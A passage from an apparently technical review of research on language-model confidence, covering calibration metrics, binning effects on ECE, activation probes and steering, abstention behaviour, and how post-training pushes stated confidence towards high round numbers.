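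Tan and colleagues also tested how well semantic entropy, a measure of how much the samples differ in meaning, separates errors from right answers. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Much of this drop is due to how the self-consistent errors were selected. Their samples had to agree completely, so they could hardly show less agreement than right answers. Probes of the models' activations did better on these errors, with AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The activations therefore held some information about correctness that could not be obtained from agreement between samples.

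Agreement among repeated samples can still be a good guide to accuracy on average. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that confidence based on this agreement is well calibrated in base models, which have had only next-token training. Instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning each disrupted this calibration. Most models that people ask for confidence have had instruction tuning, so agreement among their samples needs checking against accuracy before anyone treats it as the right confidence to report.

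### How the choice of bins changes ECE

ECE is a poor way to check whether extreme reports are justified, partly because it depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model reports 1.00 for half its answers and gets 94% of them right, and reports 0.90 for the other half and gets 92% right. If each bin includes its lower edge, ten equal bins put all the answers in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.93, so ECE is 0.02. Twenty equal bins put the two halves in separate bins, where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.06 and 0.02, so ECE doubles to 0.04.

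Splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it unchanged but never lower it, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel only within the same bin. Round numbers are a further problem because they often fall exactly on the edge of a bin. Ten bins would be enough to separate 0.90 from 1.00 if each bin included its upper edge instead of its lower one.

In real data, ECE can rise substantially with the number of bins. On MMLU, Dai and Wang calculated an ECE of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 with ten bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. The last figure is 24% higher than the first, although they report a difference of about 13%. For Llama 4 Maverick, ECE rose from 0.115 with ten bins to 0.145 with 20.

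They also tried bins with equal numbers of answers, which lowered GPT-5.2's ECE to 0.051, half the figure for 20 equal-width bins. But 41% of the model's confidence reports on MMLU were 95, so bins of equal size have to put identical reports in different bins.

The number of bins can also change a comparison. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with a probe on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. With ten bins, the two had almost the same ECE, 0.033 for stated confidence and 0.034 for the probe. With 15 bins, the probe looked clearly worse, at 0.050 against 0.037 for stated confidence.

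When a model uses only a few confidence values, it is better to give each value its own bin, because the Brier score then splits exactly into its three parts. With wider bins, the split is only approximate. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used ten bins, the three parts combined differed from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence.

Calibration remains hard to judge at confidence values a model rarely reports. If a perfectly calibrated model reports 0.6 ten times, its observed accuracy will still typically be about 15 points off. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out that this noise makes reliability look worse than it is, because the errors are squared and so increase the measured value in either direction.

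### Telling justified extremes from collapse

The most direct way to check whether extreme confidence is justified is to measure accuracy at each reported value. If a model's reports of 100 are justified, nearly all of those answers are right, and most of its errors occur at lower values. A polarised model with one cluster of reports near 95 and another near 25 could be well calibrated, as long as about 95% of the answers in the upper cluster and 25% in the lower one are right.

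Dai and Wang's MMLU results for Gemini 3.1 Pro look more like collapse. The model was right on 83% of the answers it marked 100 and on 82% of all its answers, so a user could learn almost nothing from a report of 100. But the paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent with the AUROC of 0.79 it gives for Gemini. Accuracy on answers marked 100 was so close to overall accuracy on all three question sets that the AUROC could be at most about 0.6.

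*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports evidence of collapse in small models. Overconfidence was worst where accuracy was low and the models spread their probability over several possible first tokens of the answer. World A doesn't justify this stated confidence, because the models' own token probabilities indicated uncertainty.

Discrimination is the other check, but even the best possible reports can have an AUROC of 0.5. This happens in world B, where nothing available to the model separates right answers from wrong ones. If another confidence signal for the same answers, such as a probe or agreement, separates right from wrong much better than the reports do, the reports leave out information that the model could have used.

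Ghosh and colleagues made this comparison on their 842 questions. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, but its resolution was only 0.032, compared with 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for agreement. Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, 0.147 compared with 0.171 for stated confidence.

The models chose among five verbal labels, which the researchers converted to numbers and recalibrated, so the low ECE of stated confidence does not mean that the models' raw reports were good. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared stated confidence with a probe in two reasoning models and found that stated confidence had worse reliability and lower resolution.

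Ghosh and colleagues also asked the models for confidence from 0 to 100, and 87% of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In a separate prompt, the models could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass, so passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below two-thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90. Some of the models were very small and may have misunderstood the scoring, but a model with a 90% chance of being right would have scored higher on average by answering.

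## The uncertainty signal inside the model

In the answer-or-pass test by Ghosh and colleagues, the models' choices often implied less confidence than the models reported. This could happen if a model's activations contain a finer estimate of its chance of being correct than the number it writes.

Researchers look for such an estimate with probes and interventions. A probe shows what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes too. Most interventions on confidence come from one group at Google DeepMind, whose parent company also makes the Gemma models that the group studies most, so independent replications would be valuable.

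### Where a confidence report comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it might form an estimate as it finishes the answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers.

Gemma first answered trivia questions and got 77% right. In a second prompt, it was given each question with its own answer and had to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. It used both ends of the scale, though the upper end more often, and its reports had an AUROC of 0.71.

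The two tokens that matter most here are the newline right after the answer and the colon right before the rating. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so the activations at the newline can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, something related to confidence was already present before the request.

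The researchers changed the activations in four ways. Steering adds a fixed vector, here the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence. Patching first corrupts the input, here by replacing the answer with an average over other questions. It then restores the original activations at one token in one layer to see how much of the original confidence report comes back. Noising replaces one token's activations with an average over many questions to see whether the report depends on them. Swapping replaces them with activations from a different question.

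| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Colon before the report |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Raises or lowers confidence, most at layers 21–25 | Raises or lowers confidence, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores part of the original confidence, most at layer 25 | Restores nearly all of it, after layer 30 |
| Noising | Partly disrupts the report, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupts the report, after layer 30 |
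| Swapping | Moves confidence towards the other question's level, most at layer 26 | Has the same effect in later layers |

The same interventions on the token right after the newline had almost no effect. The effects at the newline also appeared in earlier layers than those at the colon, which fits a signal stored at the newline and later read out at the colon.

The swaps are the best evidence that the newline activations encode confidence and not just a copy of the answer. Replacing a high-confidence question's newline activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered its confidence rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question had less effect.

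To trace how information about confidence reached the rating, the researchers also blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token takes in information from earlier ones. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of reports, no more than blocking it to a control token, so the model was not using its answer directly when it wrote the rating. In a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit, blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 21% of reports, and blocking it from the newline to the answer changed about 20%.

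Even then, about four in five reports stayed the same, so the newline can't be the only route. In the longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the newline had no more effect than the control. The researchers suggest that the information instead passed through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them.

Kumaran and colleagues found much the same pattern with a 0–100 scale, with maths and MMLU questions, and in the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. The reasoning model Magistral Small was a partial exception. Adding noise at its newline had little effect, probably because the reasoning text also held the same information.

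The group concludes that models compute confidence automatically as they answer. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the rating prompt begins with a statement that the model will see an answer it gave earlier. This statement comes before the newline and might itself trigger an evaluation.

The stored signal is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six such summaries together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline activations explained a further 38%. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, didn't change stated confidence. But explaining more of the variance in stated confidence doesn't mean the signal contains more information about whether the answer is right. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against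 0.71).

### Whether models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether a model's confidence also affects what it does. The experiment's four phases all used four-option factual questions. In the first, the model had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. The second added an option to abstain. In the third, the researchers steered the model's activations, and in the fourth, they told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold.

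GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase and skipped 56.6% in the second. Its first-phase confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would skip than their difficulty was. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. Skipping more than half the questions raised accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%.

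The third phase used Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on 28% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This causal effect is large but hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the steering vector. They contrasted two sets of questions, one where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and one where the two probabilities were closer. The vector therefore partly encodes the choice between answering and abstaining, so it is unsurprising that adding it shifts that choice.

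A similar problem affects the paper's estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. The measure of the confidence shift includes that probability, so it comes close to measuring the outcome itself.

The steering results also suggest that the signal tracks correctness only weakly. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering didn't change the answers themselves, the ones the model had been withholding were right about 51% of the time, only a little less often than the ones it was already giving.

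In the fourth phase, the threshold ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as it rose, and more often on questions where its confidence was low. For a question with first-phase confidence c, the fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × c − 97.6.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to its confidence, c. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's threshold was about 46%, so it abstained much more than the instruction required. Its confidence also had too large an effect, with each extra point offsetting 1.8 points of threshold instead of one. The figure was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

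Stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. It was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.3 to 0.4.

### By degrees or by a cut-off

Abstention changed gradually with confidence. In the second phase, GPT-4o's behaviour approximately followed

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((c − 77) / 20)),

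with c in percent. It abstained half the time at 77% confidence, 73% of the time at 57%, and 27% of the time at 97%. With explicit thresholds, the change was about as gradual: the fourth-phase fit puts about 17 in place of the 20 in this formula.

A sharp rule inside the model could produce the same gentle curve. Suppose the model abstains whenever some internal quantity falls below a fixed value, and the researchers' confidence measure tracks that quantity only loosely. Questions with the same measured confidence would then fall on both sides of the cut-off, and the average abstention rate would change smoothly. This is a real possibility, because the researchers measured confidence without an option to abstain, and adding the option changed the model's probabilities substantially. The curve shows that abstention changes gradually with measured confidence, but not how sharp the model's internal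 rule is.

Experimenters can more easily test whether the signal is graded when they control the difficulty of the task. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models judge simple images, for example by choosing which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured internal confidence by the gap between the logits of the two possible answers. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

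On average, the gap changed steadily with the strength of the evidence in the image. Among equally difficult images, answers were right more often when the gap was larger. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the contrast task, the gap separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the actual strength of the evidence.

The strictest test came from a standard model of decisions in neuroscience. It treats the internal evidence as

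d = Δ + ε,

where Δ is the strength of the evidence in the image and ε is random noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines the confidence. An error on an easy image requires enough noise to push d past zero, and it usually ends up only just past. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and Δ rises from 0.5 to 2, the average distance from zero rises from about 1.0 to 2.1 for right answers but falls from about 0.6 to 0.4 for wrong ones.

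Qwen showed this pattern on all three image tasks, and three other models showed it in nearly every case. The pattern also appeared when Qwen chose the larger of two cities from memory, although Qwen was right only 62% of the time. The internal signal is clearly graded in these simple choices.

The results were less clear for questions about blurred scenes with several objects. The logit gap still predicted correctness even after accounting for the amount of blur, but it didn't shrink on wrong answers as the images became clearer. The researchers point out that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so their model makes no firm prediction for this case. It is still an open question whether the signal works the same way in complex reasoning.

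In a follow-up on the contrast task, the model was told to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It abstained on 87.7% of images, although 91.2% of the answers it withheld were correct. A strict cut-off on the logit gap would have matched its decisions on 91.6% of images. Two unrelated rules that abstained this often would agree on about 78% of images by chance, so the model's behaviour was fairly close to a cut-off, but one much stricter than it had been told to use.

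### Commitment and correctness

A model could have a graded signal and act on it even if the signal poorly predicted whether the model's answers were right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a later prompt whether to send the answer to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know".

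Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, and it was positive in 15 of 16 tests of reasoning models. Confidence computed from token probabilities did not reliably predict either one better than the other.

A simple threshold could explain the difference. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60, its ratings perfectly predict whether it will answer, even if they poorly predict whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

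Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a measure of how ready a model is to commit to its answer. But deciding whether to send an answer also involves judging whether it is right. If a model mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, it will rate the answer highly and send it. The remainder could reflect such mistakes instead of a separate readiness to commit. On either interpretation, stated confidence predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

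The activations showed a similar imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold that answer, even though the model had not yet read that it could. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the last token of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared after the model had answered.

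The decision probe's readings formed two separate peaks, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. This is the best evidence for something like an internal yes-or-no decision, but it probably overstates the split, because training a probe on two groups favours the direction that best separates them. The same activations could vary smoothly in other directions.

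In the same work, the confidence numbers that Gemma 4 31B wrote left out information that was present in its token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, more than 98% of the numbers were 100, but the token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.62.

### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

Some of what looks like self-knowledge may be knowledge of which questions are hard for any model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and allowed only yes or no as a reply. In the main test, the models replied before trying the question.

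On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were harder but differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. The researchers then looked at questions where one model answered yes and another answered no. If these answers reflected each model's own abilities, the one that answered yes should do better. On a version of the reading test SQuAD without its passages, the correlation was only 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy.

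Maths questions seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models often solved the problem before they replied, so this doesn't show that the models could predict beforehand whether they would solve it.

A model's own judgement also usually predicted its correctness less well than the average judgement of all the models. Claude 3 Haiku's own yes-or-no replies, averaged over 20 attempts, predicted its correctness on SQuAD with an AUROC of 0.622, while the average over all the models reached 0.750. The group average was better in six of seven comparisons. This is consistent with Cacioli's results for small models, whose average confidence tracked difficulty much better than their saturated individual reports would suggest.

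These results don't rule out a more specific signal inside each model. Moran and Whiting didn't examine activations, and a yes-or-no answer can hide differences in degree. A simple classifier using features of the question and the model's reasoning, such as the number of hedging words, beat the model's own judgement on three of the six benchmarks. Timing also matters, because Kumaran's probes detected little information about correctness before the answer.

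*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models could use their confidence strategically, rather than asking them to report it. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasing evidence of this ability, but it was "limited in resolution". This suggests that the signal has more than two levels but is too coarse to justify every value on a 100-point scale.

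### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If the activations contain graded information about accuracy, the model's stated confidence may fail to reflect it because the model represents the two separately. Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, using one probe for accuracy and another for stated confidence.

The researchers estimated accuracy by having the model answer each question 50 times. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers, after they grouped questions with similar shares. The prompt for this probe didn't mention confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement between samples is well calibrated in base models, which also suggests that graded information exists before post-training. Some of what the probe reads may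 be the difficulty of the question.

The two probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information but does not use it when it writes the number.

The two signals may be related even though their probes are perpendicular. If one probe reads only activation A and another reads only activation B, their directions are perpendicular, but their readings will be strongly correlated if A and B usually rise together. The result could reflect a failure to read out the signal, or circuits that read it correctly and then inflate the stated confidence.

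The relationship also depended on the prompt. When the model rated its confidence without solving the question, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the question and rated itself in the same reply, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. These extremes come from different layers, so the gap between them is not the change in any one layer.

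Steering along the confidence direction changed base models' reported confidence fairly smoothly. On maths questions, it shifted Llama-3.1-8B's average from 45% to anywhere between 18% and 86%. The instruction-tuned version, steered with the base model's vector, changed more abruptly. Its average was 88% without steering and 86% with mild steering towards low confidence, but it fell to 39% at the next step. This drop doesn't show that the model had started to use the middle of the scale, because an average of 39% could come from many reports near 40% or from a mixture of very high and very low ones.

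## Why a few high values win when confidence is written down

A model can have a graded internal signal of confidence and still write the same number every time, because the reply contains only one of the many numbers the model gave some probability to. If "95" is the most probable token on both easy and hard questions, the user sees 95 on both.

In the invented example below, a model gives "95" a probability of 0.5 on three questions and spreads the other half over lower values.

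| Question | P(95) | P(90) | P(80) | P(60) | P(30) | Most probable value | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 91.5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 95 | 87.5 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95 | 76.5 |

At a temperature of zero, the model answers 95 to all three questions, even though the average of the possible values, weighted by probability, falls from 91.5 to 76.5 as the questions get harder. The token probabilities rank the questions correctly, but picking a single token loses that ranking. Token probabilities are often more informative than the written number in practice too. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, their entropy separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does.

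At a temperature of 1, it takes many samples to estimate the average accurately. Replies to the hard question have a standard deviation of 25.5 points, so the average of four replies is typically off by about 13. Lower temperatures make the most likely value even more likely. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so at T = 0.5 the probability of "95" on the hard question rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

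The weighted average can rank questions correctly and still be far too high for all of them. It also works only if the model gives lower values some probability. If "95" has a probability of 0.99, the average can't fall below 94, however hard the question is.

### Reading the digits by their probabilities

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested a weighted readout in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. Their four classification tasks were judging film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), grading reviews on five levels (SST-5), matching Amazon searches to products (ESCI), and sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics. Their main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, ran at a temperature of zero and gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

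On the 872 reviews in SST-2, Qwen wrote only eight different confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its reports were 95. Across the four tasks, its five most common values made up 92% of reports on average, compared with 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Letting the models reason first lowered these shares only to 89% and 90%.

When a model writes only a few confidence values, a user who wants to discard doubtful answers has few cut-offs to choose from. On SST-2, one cut-off discarded 23.6% of the answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next discarded 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy therefore had to discard another 140 answers, even though the first cut-off was only 0.1 percentage points short.

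The researchers' remedy uses the probabilities of all ten digits at each of the two positions:

c = Σ 10d · P(first digit = d) + Σ d · P(second digit = d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, then c = 63 + 24 + 4.5 = 91.5.

The formula treats the two digits as independent, although a model might usually follow 9 with 5 and 8 with 0. An exact calculation would require running the model once for each possible first digit. The error is usually small, because the first digit contributes most of the total. The formula also counts a first digit of 1 as ten points, although that digit would usually be the start of 100. This matters little on SST-2, where Qwen never wrote 100, but it could matter for a model that often writes 100.

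This readout increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630 on SST-2 and from 11 to 2,227 on ESCI. Reaching 98% accuracy on SST-2 then required discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%, without any extra calls to the model.

The weighted values added little information about which answers were right. Averaged over the four tasks, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. The weighted values mostly kept the order of the written ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, and their main benefit was a finer choice of cut-offs.

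### How the accuracy-rejection curve changes the ranking

The study's main score was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, or AUARC. The curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a user discards more of the least confident ones. By convention, it ends at an accuracy of 1, when no answers are left. A method that produces only a few confidence values gives only a few real points on the curve, and the area depends on how one joins them.

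Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a method gives the same top confidence to 80% of its answers, of which 72% are right. The curve of accuracy against the share of answers discarded starts at 0.70, reaches 0.72 with 20% discarded, and by convention ends at 1 with everything discarded. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.83, most of it under the segment from 0.72 to 1. No cut-off can produce that rise, because the top 80% of answers are tied. If the curve instead rises in steps, holding accuracy at the last level a user can reach, the area is 0.716.

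The choice nearly reversed the ranking of methods for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Share of the five most common values | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over four samples | 100% | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 93% | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence averaged over four samples | 45% | 0.741 | 0.734 |
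| Probability of the label token | 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Digits weighted by probability | 1% | not reported | 0.736 |

Agreement fell from first to last among the five methods on both scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the steps, which is sensible for anyone who must choose a cut-off. On that score, the weighted digits beat plain stated confidence by 2.3 points and matched the average of four samples with a quarter of the compute.

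But the 2.3-point advantage depends partly on the scoring rule. A method with almost no ties should score about the same under either rule, as the label probability does. With straight lines, plain stated confidence would then be ahead, at 0.758 against roughly 0.736. Under AUROC, which gives ties half credit, the method's advantage is less than one point. The method also needs token probabilities, which the service used for Claude didn't provide, so the researchers could test it only on Qwen.

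### The distribution behind the number

If picking the most probable token caused most of the clustering, sampling should spread the reports out. In the invented example, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 would increase the entropy of the reports from 0 to 1.9 bits. Dai and Wang made the same change with GPT-5.2 on MMLU, and entropy rose only from 1.48 to 1.72 bits. Multiples of five still made up 88% of the reports, down from 94%. For Llama 4 Maverick, their share fell from 89% to 81%. Most of the clustering was therefore already in the models' token probabilities.

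Dai and Wang also measured those probabilities directly in Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. At the point where the model writes its confidence, multiples of five made up 92% of the combined probability of the five most probable tokens in Llama and 94% in Qwen. The Qwen figure depends on how they combined two positions, since Qwen3 models write each digit as a separate token.

On a scale of 0 to 20, the shares fell to 67% and 70%, even though multiples of five make up slightly more of that scale (5 of 21 values) than of a scale of 0 to 100 (21 of 101). This fits a preference for particular familiar numbers, such as 90 and 95, better than a general preference for multiples of five.

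### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the parts of two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that favour high numbers. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the preference for high confidence just before the model wrote the number, by subtracting the average logit of six low values (0 to 30) from the average logit of six high ones (70 to 99).

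For each wrong answer, the researchers then replaced the model's answer in the conversation with the correct one and left everything else unchanged. Ideally, confidence would rise, but sometimes it fell sharply. They used those cases to find which components had kept confidence high for the wrong answer.

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. In Qwen, nearly all the important components were MLP blocks in the last third of the layers. In Llama, they were two attention heads near the middle and several MLP blocks, mostly in later layers. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on one question set were also in the top ten on each of the other two.

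In each network, 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the preference for high numbers. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference.

The researchers also steered the ten most important components away from high confidence while the model rated its answers. The table gives the steering strength with the lowest ECE for each model and question set, chosen after the results were known.

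| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

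This is good causal evidence that these components raise the reported confidence, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers a better underlying estimate. Qwen got 62.5% of the MMLU questions right, so reporting 62.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.234, better than the 0.263 it reached with steering. For Llama on PopQA, a weaker steering setting had a higher ECE (0.063) but a lower Brier score (0.146), which suggests that stronger steering made the reports less informative while bringing their average closer to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues don't give AUROC, which would have measured directly how informative the reports were.

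They also checked what the components respond to, using Qwen on PopQA. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong but plausible "priest", or the absurd "board game". Over many such cases, the preference for high numbers fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was correct (8.5 logits), equivalent to the correct one (8.2), wrong but plausible (7.7) or absurd (8.7).

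Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components track the answer the model committed to and are mostly unaffected by whether it is correct. But a model usually assigns its own answer the highest probability, so any replacement is less probable. The components might be responding to that probability, which would be a reasonable basis for confidence even though it fails on these questions. The cases were also ones where the correct answer had lowered confidence, so they can't show how correct answers affect the model's confidence in general.

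### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B's internal activity as it processed their stories about hidden objects, in which the clues either settle the answer or leave it open. They used transcoders, which replace an MLP block with a larger set of features, each active only on some inputs. They looked for features in layers 20 to 29 that were more active in one type of story and also pushed the next word towards certainty ("is", "did") or uncertainty ("might", "could").

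A small group of features caused most of the push towards uncertain words. No comparable group was found for certainty, which seemed to come from many features that were active in both types of story. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced the share of open stories in which the model correctly expressed doubt from 99% to 0%. When the top 20 certainty features were suppressed instead, the model stayed certain in every story where it should have been.

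On this account, the model expresses certainty unless the uncertainty features are active enough to override it. The researchers tested this by amplifying the same 20 features on the stories where the model had been wrongly certain. Amplifying them to 2.5 times their normal strength corrected 32 of the 34 errors in the sentence format. Amplifying them to three times their normal strength changed 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers to "I don't know".

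On the numeric scale from 1 to 5, however, amplifying them threefold changed only one of 241 errors. The average score fell slightly, but "5" had a probability of about 0.95, so a small shift couldn't change the most probable token. A weighted readout wouldn't help much either, because the average score would be about 4.8 even if all the remaining probability were on "1".

The researchers chose the features for their effect on words such as "might", which may be one reason they worked better on words than on numbers. Even so, doubt strong enough to change this model's wording almost never changed its number.

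Mazzaccara and colleagues found no features dedicated to certainty, while Zhao and colleagues found a small set of components that raise confidence. Both results can be true. An MLP block contains many features, so a few blocks could raise confidence through features that also have other functions. The two groups also studied different models, and Mazzaccara and colleagues selected their features using words instead of numbers.

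### Before and after post-training

These studies of components used post-trained models, so they can't show when the preference for high numbers arose. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions gives better evidence of that. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six such pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It tests the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant.

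The models rated all four options of each MMLU question separately, so three-quarters of the options they rated were wrong. Reporting 100% for everything would give an ECE of 0.75. Averaged over the six pairs, ECE was:

| Confidence measure | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
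| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made every measure worse. The chat format also made them worse on average, but by less, and in Llama 3.1 8B it improved the ECE of stated percentages from 0.65 to 0.51.

The base models in the table had well-calibrated token probabilities, but their stated percentages were poor. Post-training therefore didn't create the gap between internal and stated confidence, at least in these models. However, base models may be bad at following a request for a percentage, so their poor answers don't necessarily reflect a tendency to choose high numbers.

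Post-training seems to raise the confidence numbers considerably. In Miao and Ungar's maths test, average confidence was 45% for the base Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for the instruction-tuned version. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared three more pairs and found that instruction tuning consistently changed the models' confidence in their answers, although accuracy changed little and the calibration of their probabilities got worse.

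Such comparisons treat post-training as a single step. Explaining why models tend to give high numbers requires separating the effects of human text, preference training, reinforcement learning on correct answers, and the chat format.

### Number habits in human text

Base models learn from text that people wrote, and survey respondents who estimate a percentage chance mostly give multiples of five or ten. This could explain why models write 90 and 95 much more often than 93. It doesn't explain why the numbers are so high, because people who have no idea of the answer often say 50, which models seldom do.

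Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often numbers occur in pretraining text. They cite a correlation of 0.93 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen between the probability each model assigns to multiples of five and the share of its reports that are multiples of five. But at a temperature of zero, the model reports the most probable token, so these two quantities are bound to be closely related. A direct test would count the numbers in the training text, or change those counts and train a new model. The explanation is plausible for round numbers, but there is no causal evidence for it yet.

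### Preference training

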